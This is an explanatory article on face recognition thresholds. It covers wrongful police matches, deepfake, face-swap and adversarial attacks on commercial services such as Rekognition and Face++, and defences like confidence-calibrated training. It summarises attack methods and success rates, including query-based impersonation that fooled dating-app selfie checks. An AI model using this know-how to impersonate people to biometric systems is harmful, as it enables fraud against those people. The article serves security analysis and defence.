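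The critics' strongest evidence is the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away after a face recognition search. According to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Choudhury offered officers proof of work meetings in Southampton that day, but they took him into custody. His photograph was in the system only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours.

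One case cannot show how often this happens or whether a higher threshold would have prevented it. The police chiefs' council had recorded no wrongful arrests from PND searches by November 2025, but those records do not show how many people officers questioned by mistake. When an MP asked for an estimate of how many misidentifications bias might have caused, the Home Office's reply, *Police* (2026), did not give one.

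### Who may lower a setting

One chief constable sets the PND threshold for every force on behalf of the police chiefs' council, a minister said in the Home Office's *Police* (2026) answer of March 25. The Home Office issues no guidance on what the threshold should be. The main legal constraint is the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to give due regard to equality. The chief constable must therefore consider the unequal error rates, but the duty sets no limit on them.

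Each force can change its own threshold for live cameras without a judge's approval. South Wales Police allows a lower threshold only "with a full rationale". The Home Office told Parliament in February 2026 that it had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live use.

In November 2026, the government promised legislation that would restrict live cameras to areas where officers believe wanted people could be present. This restriction would not in itself set a threshold. The government had also proposed a new oversight body with the power to set standards, which could include limits on error rates.

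## Deepfakes tested on three celebrity recognition services

The police searches used genuine photographs, so the mistakes came from lookalikes and poor images. For *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021), Tariq, Jeon and Woo, computer scientists from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, instead submitted about 16,200 deepfakes of famous people to the celebrity recognition services of Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver. Their results describe the services as they were in early 2021.

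### How the test worked

Celebrity recognition suited the experiment because the vendor supplies the gallery, which meant the researchers did not have to enrol anyone. The services also return a score with each name, and the web has plenty of pictures of famous people to make fakes from. Google offered celebrity recognition too but turned down the researchers' formal request to use it, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

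Tariq and colleagues used five datasets covering 286 celebrities, including film stars, singers, athletes and politicians. Three were already public, and the researchers made the other two. The datasets contained face swaps, reenactments and blended faces. The researchers took faces from the frames of the fake videos and asked each service who was in the picture. They report 16,239 fakes, but the five datasets add up to 16,194, a difference too small to affect the results.

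Few companies would use celebrity recognition to log customers in, but the conference version (Tariq, Jeon and Woo, 2022) warns that developers may build log-in systems on face recognition services, and most vendors make no specific claim that their services withstand deepfakes. A targeted attack on a celebrity service is the closer comparison to an attack on a log-in system. The comparison is still rough, because the celebrity service chooses among everyone in a large gallery, while a log-in check compares two faces.

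### What the services answered

A deepfake counted as a non-targeted success if the service returned any name, and as a targeted success only if it returned the intended name, so every targeted success is also a non-targeted one. Naver's two success rates add up to more than 100%, which confirms that the categories overlap.

The next table gives the combined results for all five datasets. The last two columns follow by subtraction.

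| Service | Non-targeted success | Targeted success | Named a different celebrity | Returned no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50.6% | 28.0% | 22.6% | 49.4% |
| Microsoft | 37.0% | 33.1% | 3.9% | 63.0% |
| Naver | 99.6% | 4.7% | 94.9% | 0.4% |

The non-targeted success rate is the service's coverage on fakes. Naver almost never abstained, so it had the highest non-targeted rate of the three services. It also had the lowest targeted rate. Neither ranking is strong evidence of how well it resisted deepfakes, because a service that named people at random would also have a high non-targeted rate and a low targeted one.

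Microsoft abstained most often, but 89% of the names it did return were the intended ones, compared with 55% for Amazon and 5% for Naver. A bank would be more worried by Microsoft's result, since fakes passed for the chosen person most often on that service. A newsroom might be more worried by Amazon's, because Amazon identified 226 of every 1,000 fakes as a celebrity who had nothing to do with the picture.

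Success rates varied widely between datasets. Against Microsoft, 78.0% of the fakes in the most successful dataset passed for the intended celebrity, while the success rate for blended faces was 21.2%. The highest targeted rate against Amazon was 68.7%. VentureBeat also reports that Amazon's service mistook deepfakes of one celebrity for another 40% of the time. That figure is presumably from a single dataset, because the combined rate was 22.6%.

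An average over five datasets depends on how many fakes of each kind the researchers included. The highest rates are a better guide to the risk from an attacker who knows which kind works best and uses it. The conference version's abstract gives only the 78.0% figure.

An attacker can also try several pictures of the same person, so the share of people they can impersonate may be much higher than the share of pictures that succeed. The fakes in one public dataset impersonated 94 of 100 celebrities to Microsoft's service, presumably with at least one successful picture each. If each picture had an independent 33.1% chance of success, an attacker with five pictures of the same person would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since some faces are harder to imitate than others, but a service that allows many attempts loses much of the protection that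 a low success rate per picture seems to offer.

### Where each service stopped answering

The services' results differed partly because they had different minimum scores for returning a name. Tariq and colleagues inferred from the returned scores that Amazon gave no name below a confidence of about 55%, and Microsoft gave none below about 70%. Naver returned names with scores as low as 0.01%.

The lowest score among thousands of answers can't be below the floor and is probably close to it. Naver's service therefore had effectively no floor. It behaved like the closed-set systems described earlier, which always return the nearest enrolled person.

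Microsoft had the highest confidence floor and answered least often, Amazon was in the middle on both, and Naver had the lowest floor and answered almost every time. But the three vendors use different scales and galleries, so these results don't show that Amazon could have matched Microsoft's coverage by raising its floor to 70.

Naver's result is especially hard to interpret without knowing who is in its gallery. Tariq and colleagues raise the problem of regional bias, meaning that a vendor's gallery may cover celebrities from some regions better than others. A Korean company has good reason to enrol Korean celebrities first, and a service cannot name someone who is not in its gallery. If only one in ten of the celebrities in the test were in Naver's gallery, its targeted success rate of 4.7% over all the fakes would be 47% for the people it could have named, which is worse than either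 American service's combined rate.

Naver's 94.9% rate of wrong names may also have little to do with deepfakes. A service with no minimum confidence threshold would also name the nearest lookalike for a genuine photograph of someone outside its gallery. A tester would have to submit genuine photographs of the same celebrities to measure how much the manipulation contributed. If Naver named the wrong person for 90% of those, almost all of the non-targeted "success" rate would reflect ordinary false positives.

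### What a threshold of 90 would have changed

A customer's own threshold has an effect only if it is higher than the lowest score the service reports. A threshold of 60 would have removed no names from Microsoft's results, and from Amazon's only those that scored between about 55 and 60.

At most 4.3% of Naver's answers scored above 90, so a threshold of 90 would have cut the number of fakes it named from 996 in 1,000 to 43 or fewer. Customers who checked the scores could therefore have largely avoided its high non-targeted rate.

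The same threshold would have been much less effective at Microsoft. On blended faces, 74.4% of the successful attacks scored above 90, so the threshold would have reduced the success rate only from 21.2% to about 16%.

This calculation treats 74.4% as a share of the successful attacks. It can't be a share of all the blended faces submitted, because only 21.2% succeeded at any score. A figure caption in the study also ties the high-confidence shares to successful attacks. The appendix can't confirm this, because its tables of average scores leave out the blended faces.

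A single number, 90, thus removes at least 95.7% of one vendor's names and about a quarter of another's.

### What a threshold would have cost

The figures above come from the only threshold at which Tariq and colleagues counted high scores. The most important missing figure is the number of genuine photographs that each possible threshold would discard.

Suppose Microsoft's service correctly named 950 of 1,000 genuine photographs at its confidence floor. Raising the threshold to 90 might leave 930 of those correct names or only 560, a loss of 20 or 390. The published success rates are consistent with both outcomes.

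The difference matters more because most pictures are genuine. If one picture in 100 is a blended face, 100,000 pictures include 1,000 blends and 99,000 genuine photographs. The threshold would stop 54 of the blends but also remove either 1,980 or 38,610 correct names. That is about 37 correct names lost for every blend stopped in the first case and 715 in the second. An image library would probably want neither result, but a newsroom checking one suspicious video might accept either.

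In the study, Amazon's service gave 902 of 3,200 deepfakes, or 28%, a higher confidence score than a real picture of the same celebrity. No threshold can accept the real picture in such a pair and reject the fake. If the fake scores 96 and the real picture 91, for example, a threshold of 90 accepts both, one of 95 accepts only the fake, and one of 99 rejects both.

Each of these 902 pairs therefore produces at least one mistake, whatever the threshold. Adding up the fakes accepted and the genuine pictures rejected, the total must be at least 902 out of 3,200 pairs:

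share of fakes accepted + share of genuine pictures rejected ≥ 28%

A customer who wanted to keep 95% of the genuine pictures could reject at most 160 of them, so at least 742 fakes, or 23%, would pass. The true number could be much higher, because this minimum counts only the pairs in which the fake scored higher than the genuine picture, and a fake that scored one point lower would pass almost as easily.

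The study's appendix gives average scores for real photographs and for fakes in the four datasets other than the blended faces, but these averages can't replace a count of how many pass at each threshold. For example, two fakes that score 99 and 61 have the same average as two that each score 80, but only the first pair includes one that passes a threshold of 90.

### When the name is correct and the picture is false

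Tariq and colleagues counted every name a service returned as a successful attack. Whether the service also made a mistake depends on the kind of fake and what the customer wanted to know.

A reenactment shows a person's own face, so a service that names the senator in a faked speech has recognised the face correctly. The mistake is to conclude that the senator gave the speech. According to VentureBeat, Tariq and colleagues attributed the high success of their attacks to deepfakes' tendency to preserve the identity of the person in the target video, as a good reenactment is meant to do.

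This also makes it less surprising that some fakes scored higher than real photographs. A generated image may show the actor facing the camera in even light, while a real one may show the same actor in profile, ten years older or wearing a hat.

For some customers, naming the person in a deepfake is better than abstaining. An archivist collecting every fake video of a politician needs a service that recognises the politician in them. A company that admits people by their faces needs the service to abstain on fakes, because it cares whether the person was there.

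Results for face swaps are harder to interpret. If an actor's face replaces a tennis player's, the picture shows the actor's features on the player's head and body, and the attacker wants the service to identify the actor. If it identifies the tennis player instead, the targeted attack fails but the non-targeted attack still counts as a success, even though the service has named the person who was in front of the camera. The non-targeted success rate may therefore include some answers that a customer would consider correct.

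Errors on blended faces are the hardest to excuse, because no single name is right and abstention is the sensible response. Microsoft abstained on most of them. But about three-quarters of the successful blends scored above 90, and a customer couldn't tell from such a score that the face was a mixture. If someone got a blended photograph onto an identity card, both people in the blend might be able to use it.

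If good reenactments of a senator reach a given score as often as genuine videos do, the score is no evidence that the senator was present, just as it did not help the bank against equally convincing deepfakes. If half of the videos a newsroom receives of the senator are such reenactments, half of those the service labels with the senator's name will be fake.

### Later tests of swaps

The three services' results are old, but a more recent experiment found that commercial face comparison still matches swapped faces. In *FaceSwapGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took photographs of 100 different people as victims and put each face onto 10 other pictures, using two swapping methods, FaceShifter and SimSwap. This gave 1,000 swaps per method. They then tested whether the comparison services of Baidu, Tencent and Face++ matched each swap to the victim.

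| Service | FaceShifter swaps matched | SimSwap swaps matched | Matched after the victim's photo was protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 91.6% | 94.4% | 0% and 0% |
| Tencent | 95.4% | 97.9% | 1.7% and 5.2% |
| Face++ | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.5% and 6.7% |

The design of both methods makes a high match rate likely. An identity encoder turns the victim's photograph into a vector, much as a face recognition model does. The generator then produces a face that keeps this identity but takes its expression, lighting and background from the other picture, so the new face's vector lies close to the victim's.

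The last column of the table shows a test of this explanation. Wang and colleagues changed the pixel values in the victims' photographs by at most 9 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, to push the encoder's vector away from the person's real one. FaceShifter and SimSwap fakes made from these altered photographs rarely matched the victim. When they computed the changes on a different open-source model, FaceNet, protection was weaker, and Face++ still matched 16.7% of the SimSwap fakes. Swaps match the victim because they carry over the identity vector, so the match fails when that vector is wrong.

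Lower picture quality does not have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also tested an older kind of protection, which adds changes that visibly distort the generated picture. The commercial services still matched over 93% of the distorted fakes, and some of these scored higher than the clean ones. A person may reject such a picture at a glance even though its match score is high.

Wang and colleagues report a threshold of 69.101 for Face++, which corresponds to one false match in 10,000 if the scale has not changed since 2017. Swaps passed at least 99.3% of the time, almost 10,000 times as often as a stranger would. In the earlier example of a bank with 1,000 impostors among a million log-ins, an average of about 0.1 impostors would get in at that threshold if none used swaps. If 100 of them could submit swaps as good as these, about 99 would get in.

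Wang and colleagues compared each swap with the same photograph they had used to make it. A bank would compare the swap with a different picture, such as an old passport photograph, and it would probably score lower. The 1,000 swaps per method come from only 100 victims and 10 background pictures, so one victim with an unusual face affects ten results.

The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) describes a better design for such a test. For face swaps, it keeps back one video of the person to serve as the enrolled sample and compares 24 fakes with it. It also sets a separate threshold for each of five open-source recognition models, so that each accepts a chosen share of strangers. The success rate is the share of fakes whose cosine similarity with the enrolled face passes that threshold:

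success rate = (number of fakes with cos(enrolled, fake) > τ) / (number of fakes)

Here τ is the model's own threshold. Applying this design to commercial services at several values of τ, with genuine photographs alongside the fakes, would provide the threshold sweep that the 2021 study lacks.

FaceShifter dates from 2019 and SimSwap from 2020, so even the 2025 test used generators of about the same age as those in the celebrity study. Newer generators may produce more convincing pictures, but the match rates are already too high to rise much. A new test would be more useful if it measured how often a swap passes against a different enrolled photograph at a strict threshold.

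### Edited photographs of the same person

A fake can also be an altered photograph of the right person. In *Can Pretrained Face Verification Models Distinguish True Identity from Deepfakes?*, Ng and Plataniotis (2024) used an image generator called StarGAN to change the apparent gender or age of people in photographs. They then used three older recognition models, VGG-Face, FaceNet and DeepFace, to compare the edited images with genuine photographs of the same people, and counted each match as an error.

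VGG-Face rejected only about 60% of the edited photographs. FaceNet rejected 93% of the gender edits and 82% of the age edits, and DeepFace rejected 94% and 85%, respectively. However, FaceNet and DeepFace also accepted fewer genuine pairs, about 53% to 55%, compared with 71% for VGG-Face.

With VGG-Face, genuine photographs passed 1.8 times as often as photographs with the gender changed (70.7% against 40.1%). With FaceNet, they passed 7.9 times as often (52.6% against 6.7%). FaceNet's scores therefore carried more information about the edits, but a customer would have had to turn away almost half of real users to benefit.

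The three models rejected about 95% or more of the edited photographs that showed a different person from the enrolled one. They were much worse at detecting alterations to the enrolled person's own face. Face recognition is supposed to work this way, because models are trained to ignore differences in age, which an age edit imitates.

The exact rates deserve little weight. DeepFace rejected 94% of gender edits in one of the two experiments and 77% in the other, although both compared edited photographs with genuine ones of the same people. The models are also older than most software now on sale. FaceNet scores 99.6% on a standard test of ordinary photographs but accepted only half of the genuine pairs here, which suggests that the threshold or the choice of photographs was unsuitable.

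As with reenactments, whether a match counts as an error depends on the purpose. A match is correct when someone adds an age-edited photograph of themselves to a photo album, but the service might give the same score to someone committing fraud by editing a stolen photograph to look like a fresh selfie.

### The services since 2021

Microsoft and Amazon declined to comment on the study when VentureBeat asked in 2021. The conference version added tests of open-source recognition tools and of a defence called adversarial training, which trains a model on deceptive examples. This defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks to as little as 1.26%.

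Amazon still offers celebrity recognition. Naver was advertising a celebrity recognition service in December 2021, according to the references in *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2022). It is unclear whether Microsoft and Naver still offer theirs.

The concern about log-in systems was justified. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports that several face recognition services use Amazon Rekognition or Tencent Cloud to compare faces, and that the choice is typically public. An attacker can therefore buy access to the same software and test pictures on it before trying them on the real target.

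None of the 2021 rates can be carried over to these systems. The vendors may have replaced their models since, and a log-in service sets its own threshold on a face comparison, while the celebrity services applied their vendors' floors to a search. A very high threshold does not necessarily make up for this uncertainty. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) impersonated people to Rekognition more than 92% of the time at a threshold of 99, using no more than 100 score queries for each person.

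## Adversarial images and the threshold

A deepfake gets past a face recognition service by scoring high. An attacker can design an adversarial image to score either high or low, so a stricter threshold stops some of the attacks that need a high score but makes those that need a low score easier.

### One threshold, two attacks

Suppose a service scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1. Normally, an enrolled person who wants to avoid recognition scores 0.72 against their enrolled photograph, and an alteration lowers this by 0.05. A stranger who wants to pass as someone else scores 0.10 against the victim's photograph, and an alteration raises this by 0.45.

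| Attack | Original score | Altered score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.72 | 0.67 | Match, so the attack fails | No match, so the attack succeeds |
| Impersonation | 0.10 | 0.55 | Match, so the attack succeeds | No match, so the attack fails |

The evader has to lower the score by more than 0.22 at a threshold of 0.5, but only by more than 0.02 at a threshold of 0.7. The same increase in the threshold raises the change the impersonator needs by only 50%, from 0.40 to 0.60.

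A threshold of 0.6 would stop both attacks in this example. Let g be the genuine score, a the amount the evader can take off it, s the stranger's score and b the amount the impersonator can add. A threshold T stops both attacks only if:

s + b < T ≤ g − a

Such a threshold exists when a + b is less than g − s. Here a + b is 0.50 and g − s is 0.62, which leaves a margin of 0.12. If the evader could lower the score by 0.20 instead of 0.05, the altered genuine pair would score 0.52, below the impersonator's 0.55, and at least one attack would succeed at any threshold.

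The owner then has to decide which attack matters more, and the answer can differ between two uses of the same software. At log-in, a bank wants a high threshold to guard against impersonation. When the bank searches its records to see whether a new applicant already holds an account under another name, a high threshold helps a fraudster avoid a match, so reusing the log-in threshold would weaken the search.

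Some attackers need both impersonation and evasion to work, because a criminal who passes as someone else also doesn't want the software to recognise them. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that when the attacker could not see inside the target model, most altered pictures that succeeded at impersonation failed at evasion. One picture's vector can be close to the vectors of two people. If the picture scores 0.55 against the victim and 0.67 against the attacker's own enrolled photograph, it matches both at a threshold of 0.5 and neither at 0.7. A search that returned only the top match would return the attacker's name.

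### A wrong name or no name

In a search, an evader's altered picture may score closer to a bystander's enrolled picture than to the evader's own. Suppose Ann alters her photograph so that it scores 0.45 against her own enrolled picture and 0.48 against that of Beth, who looks a little like her. A service without a threshold returns Beth as the match, while one with a threshold of 0.5 returns no match. Both results are successful non-targeted attacks, but only the first puts Beth at risk.

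Much of the research on evasion comes from people who build privacy tools that alter photographs before users post them online. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) argues that such tools should aim for evasion and avoid impersonation. A user who chose to be mistaken for a particular person and then broke the law could make that person a suspect. With evasion, the service usually either reports the face as unknown or matches it to a wrong person the user did not choose, and its threshold strongly influences which.

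A confidence threshold does not guarantee that a system will abstain on unusual inputs. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) describes a test with 5,000 people enrolled at both Rekognition and Azure. The researchers searched for faces that software had rebuilt from face vectors, as someone with a stolen database might do. Some searches returned no match. Searches returned the right person less than 5% of the time, but the false positive rate reached 85%, and many of the wrong matches were to the same few people. On Rekognition, between 54% and 86% of the wrong matches, depending on the method, were to someone who had also been matched to another rebuilt picture. These pictures were crude reconstructions, not careful attacks, but an enrolled person whose face happened to match them could be misidentified repeatedly.

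### Evasion on commercial services

The older studies show that evasion works against commercial software but provide little evidence about thresholds. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) altered the gallery photographs of 100 people and then searched for them with new, unaltered pictures. Rekognition ranked the right person first in 93.7% of searches before the alteration and 0.6% after it. On Azure, the figure fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. After the alteration, the right person appeared among Rekognition's top 50 candidates in only 2.4% of searches. The test scored ranked lists without a threshold, so it doesn't show whether the failed searches would have returned the wrong person or no one if a threshold had been applied.

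*Face-Off* (2020) converted the scores of Azure, Face++ and Rekognition to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all three, although the same number is much stricter on Azure's scale than on Face++'s. *ReFace* (2022) also used 0.5 for Rekognition and Azure and described it as the default for both, but Amazon's default for comparing faces is 80 out of 100. Since a low threshold makes evasion harder, the Rekognition results in both papers probably understate how well evasion would work at the default.

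Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. They altered 100 photographs and compared each with its original on Rekognition, at thresholds from about 5 to 90. The table gives the share of altered photographs that escaped a match, for a standard attack and for the strongest of the four they tried. It also gives the result for 300 pairs of unaltered photographs of different people.

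| Threshold | Standard attack escapes | Strongest attack escapes | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 21% | 0 of 300 |
| 50 | 5% | 53% | 0 of 300 |
| 80 | 8% | 74% | 0 of 300 |
| 90 | 13% | 78% | 0 of 300 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 80 let the strongest attack succeed three and a half times as often. It did not change the number of strangers accepted, because none of the 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10. A higher threshold does reduce false matches, but 300 pairs are too few to show it. They can only rule out false match rates above about 1.2%, and a bank cares about rates thousands of times smaller.

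Evasion might be easier in practice than these figures suggest. Each altered photograph was compared with its own original, a pair that would have scored close to 100 without the alteration. A deployed system compares different photographs of a person, taken years apart or in different light, and their scores start lower, sometimes below 80. However, a gallery may hold several pictures of the evader, and the altered picture must then fail to match any of them.

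Face++ gave similar results. At a threshold that accepted 1% of strangers, 13% of photographs altered by the standard attack escaped recognition, as did 89% of those altered by the strongest. In *AEGIS*, Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues (2025) altered the colours of animated 3D models of people's heads to stop anyone using the models to impersonate those people on camera. At a threshold of 62.3, which the vendor associates with one false match in 1,000, Face++ matched every unaltered model to the right person. It matched 71.7% at the smallest alteration but no more than 3.3% at the larger ones.

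That threshold may be looser than documented. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran their 300 pairs of strangers through Face++ at the setting documented as accepting one in 1,000, and it accepted five (1.7%). A looser threshold should make evasion harder, so an unusually strict setting does not explain the AEGIS result.

### Why laboratory figures mislead

Many published evasion rates are much higher than the rates seen on commercial services. The standard attack hid 72% of its photographs in the laboratory, but 8% of the same photographs evaded Rekognition at a threshold of 80. Another attack's rate fell from 100% to 18%. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced much of the gap to the way researchers prepare images for their models. Commercial services find the face, straighten it and crop it, while most of the 13 methods the team surveyed shrank the whole photograph or cropped it roughly without straightening.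 The changes an attack makes to a photograph depend on how the software samples the pixels, and straightening the face alters that sampling. The team's strongest attacks accounted for the straightening, which is why they also worked on commercial services.

The thresholds in these laboratory tests were wrong as well. Ten of the 13 methods use the same four threshold values, one for each of four open-source models. Researchers have copied these values from paper to paper since 2021. They are supposed to accept 1% of strangers, but on whole photographs they accept between 2.3% and 5.4%, because a model gives pictures of different people higher similarity scores when the backgrounds are included.

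A threshold that is too low makes evasion attacks look less successful than they are and impersonation attacks look more successful. For the MobileFace model, the copied threshold is 0.302, and the correct one for whole photographs is 0.402. If an altered genuine pair scores 0.35, it still matches at the copied threshold, so the evasion seems to fail, but it succeeds at the correct threshold. An altered pair of strangers with the same score would be a successful impersonation at the copied threshold but not at the correct one. When Parlayıcı and colleagues re-ran two published impersonation methods that disguise their changes as make-up, correcting the thresholds cut the success rates from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

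Some studies avoid the problem by giving no success rate. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports the average scores of its impersonation pictures on Face++ and on Alibaba's service. As with the 2021 deepfakes, averages don't show how many pictures would pass the threshold.

### Impersonation on commercial services

The early impersonation tests were small. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked Tencent's face verification at a threshold of 90, using ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries for each pair. With their best method, a picture had to change by an average of about 13 steps per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale to pass, compared with more than 30 for the two older methods they tried.

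*SemanticAdv* (2019) includes results at two thresholds. One attack got 37.2% of its images past Face++ at the threshold for one false match in 1,000, and 20.4% at the threshold for one in 10,000. On Alibaba's service, the figures were 18% and 9.5%. The stricter threshold is meant to cut false matches by 90%, but on both services it cut successful attacks by only about half.

More recent attacks generate a new face instead of altering a photograph. The new face does not have to look like the victim to a human viewer, so it is not a deepfake of the victim. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) made faces that Rekognition matched to a target even though the faces appeared to be of a different gender or race. In their main tests, up to 93.9% of attacks succeeded at the default threshold of 80 and up to 13.7% at 99. With celebrity photographs as targets,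 the best success rate at 99 was 41%.

The researchers also tested the constructed faces on dating apps, using only pictures of themselves. They set up profiles with these faces, and then the real person took the app's live selfie check. Bumble and Badoo, which are publicly known to use Rekognition, gave the profiles verification badges, and the attack partly worked on Tinder. The selfie check saw a real, live person but compared them with a false profile picture. A user who trusted the badge could be talking to someone of a different gender from the person in the profile, which is useful to a romance scammer.

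At that point, a customer could still have considered Amazon's recommended threshold of 99 a strong defence. An earlier method using 100 score queries per victim had a reported success rate of 13.9% at a threshold of 90. *Breaking High Confidence*, from August 2026, re-ran that method on the same service and compared it with a new one that also used 100 queries. The victims came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the public collection that Günther and colleagues used.

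| Rekognition threshold | Earlier method, re-run | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21.1% | 99.9% |
| 90 | 9.3% | 99.8% |
| 99 | 0.3% | 92.8% |

On two other collections, the new method succeeded 95.2% and 96.9% of the time at a threshold of 99. The earlier method scored 9.3% in the re-run instead of 13.9%, possibly because the re-run used a newer version of Rekognition, and such figures can go out of date quickly.

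The threshold of 99 worked very well against the earlier method, but it mainly raised the number of queries the new one needed. At thresholds of 80 and 90, the new attack's success rate came close to 100% with 60 queries. At 99, the attack began to succeed often only after about 50 queries and needed the full 100 to reach 92.8%.

A threshold of 99 may reject genuine users more often than these constructed faces, since it rejected almost half of the genuine pairs in AWS's sample. The comparison is rough because the photographs came from different collections and each constructed face was compared with the picture whose scores had guided the attack. Still, a customer who moved to 99 to stop this attack could turn away many real users and few attackers.

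The attack requires scores against the victim's enrolled face, which a service may hide from users, although its own developers might see them. The researchers sent their pictures directly to Amazon's service and did not test them through a camera or against any system in use. Their best faces were only 128 pixels wide, and success at a threshold of 99 fell to 53.9% with a generator that produced faces 512 pixels wide.

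A human reviewer might catch these faces more easily than a deepfake, since many look nothing like the victim. In an evasion attack, a reviewer would probably recognise the person in the altered photograph at once, but may never see the photograph if the service returns no match.

### Why the false match rate does not predict attacks

The false match rate (FMR) covers only ordinary strangers, whom the standards call zero-effort impostors. Face vectors can be pictured as points on the surface of a ball. The threshold sets the size of a small patch around each enrolled person's point, and any picture whose vector falls inside the patch counts as a match. The FMR is the share of ordinary strangers whose vectors fall inside it. A higher threshold makes the patch smaller, and at an FMR of one in a million hardly anyone lands there by accident. Attackers do much better because they can alter an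 image to move its vector toward the patch. If the service returns scores, each score reveals something about where the patch lies. A smaller patch then requires more precise changes to the image, but this is much less of an obstacle than needing a million random tries.

*Breaking High Confidence* also gives results for open-source models, each with its threshold set so that one stranger in a million would pass. Two of the models in the table had special training that might help them resist the attack.

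| Model, at an FMR of 1 in a million | Constructed faces accepted |
|---|---|
| TopoFR | 89.3% |
| SphereFace-R | 84.9% |
| Model trained to spread faces evenly among the vectors | 41.3% |
| ViT-KPRPE | 32.6% |
| Model trained for stricter thresholds | 0.13% |

The attack succeeded almost 700 times as often against the weakest of these five models as against the strongest, a difference that a buyer comparing them by FMR would miss. Even against the strongest model, the attack's 0.13% success rate was 1,300 times the false match rate for ordinary strangers.

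Choosing which faces to submit helps an attacker even without any scores from the victim's account. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* concerns faces that each match unusually many people. Such faces exist because face vectors are spread unevenly, so some positions have far more neighbours than others. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim submits a handful of these faces and hopes that one matches.

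At a threshold set for one false match in 10,000, an attacker with 30 ordinary photographs should succeed about 0.3% of the time, and the measured rate on Rekognition was 0.29% for one collection of victims. With 30 constructed faces, the rate was 0.82%. Across all settings with thresholds of one in 10,000 or stricter, the constructed faces succeeded 1.75 to 6.57 times as often as ordinary ones on Rekognition, and up to 9.5 times as often on an open-source model. The faces that worked on Rekognition looked like white men, but the people they matched included women and people of other races.

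These rates are still low for a single account, but they matter more in a search, where the attacker can pass for anyone enrolled. On a second collection, with 30 tries and a threshold set for one false match in 100,000, ordinary photographs matched 0.045% of victims and constructed ones matched 0.153%. By the gallery formula, assuming independent comparisons, the chance of matching at least one person in a gallery of 1,000 rises from 36% with ordinary photographs to 78% with constructed ones. An owner who chose the gallery size from the FMR alone would have underestimated the risk by half.

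### Training a model for stricter thresholds

The best result in the table of open-source models came from a change in training. A developer can train a model from scratch to keep photographs of the same person above a higher cosine similarity, then use a higher threshold while rejecting fewer genuine users than if the threshold were simply raised on a finished model. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* proposes this defence and describes a prototype, against which the paper's own attack succeeded over 80% less often.

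Their reasoning gives a rough idea of why it might work. For vectors with d entries and a cosine threshold of τ, they estimate that an attacker needs at least this many score queries, k:

k ≥ d × τ²

For vectors of 512 entries, the formula gives about 60 queries at a cosine of 0.34 and about 138 at 0.52. Doubling the threshold would quadruple the number. But the estimate assumes that a victim's vector may point in any direction. The vectors of real faces cluster, and the 2026 method used this to pass thresholds of more than 0.5 with only 100 queries. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the trend than for guaranteeing how many queries an attack will need.

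The 0.13% figure is encouraging, but it comes from an attack guided by only one model. The attack depends on the guide and the target arranging faces in similar ways, and a target with unusual training may match this guide poorly. An attacker who trained a guide the same way as the target might do better. The 2025 and 2026 papers also come from the same university department and share a senior researcher, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

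### Training a model to decline

A model could also learn to recognise that something is wrong with a picture and refuse to answer. Most of the research on this concerns ordinary image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the model on altered pictures labelled with the correct answers, but it doesn't make the model's confidence a safe filter. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) looked for the altered pictures on which such a model was most confident, and found many that passed a cut-off of 0.99, even with the smallest alterations tested.

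Stutz and colleagues therefore trained the confidence itself. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), the model learns to be sure about normal pictures and unsure about altered ones. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) explains how the training targets change with the size of the alteration. With K classes, the model should assign these probabilities:

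true class: λ + (1 − λ)/K

every other class: (1 − λ)/K

λ is 1 for an unaltered picture and falls to 0 once the alteration reaches a chosen size. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 1 for an unaltered picture, 0.46 for an altered one with λ = 0.4, and 0.1 for a heavily altered one, the same as random guessing. A model that met these targets and used a threshold of 0.6 would accept the unaltered picture and decline the other two.

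This method can also help against attacks the model has not seen. The only altered pictures used in training were ones in which every pixel had changed by a limited amount, but the model also declined pictures with larger changes, pictures with a few heavily changed pixels, and pictures with a hostile frame around the edge. It was more accurate on normal pictures than a model with ordinary adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues tested it with seven attacks, which they redesigned to produce high confidence, and reported the worst result across all of them. This makes the evidence stronger than usual, since a defence often looks good only because nobody has attacked it directly.

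*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) describes a mismatch between training and use. Training controls the probability of the true class, but in use the true class is unknown, so the service relies on the highest probability among all classes. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, its confidence in "dog" may be high even though training kept its confidence in "cat" low. The paper proposes training a second output to estimate the probability of the true class, and using it alongside the ordinary confidence when deciding whether to decline.

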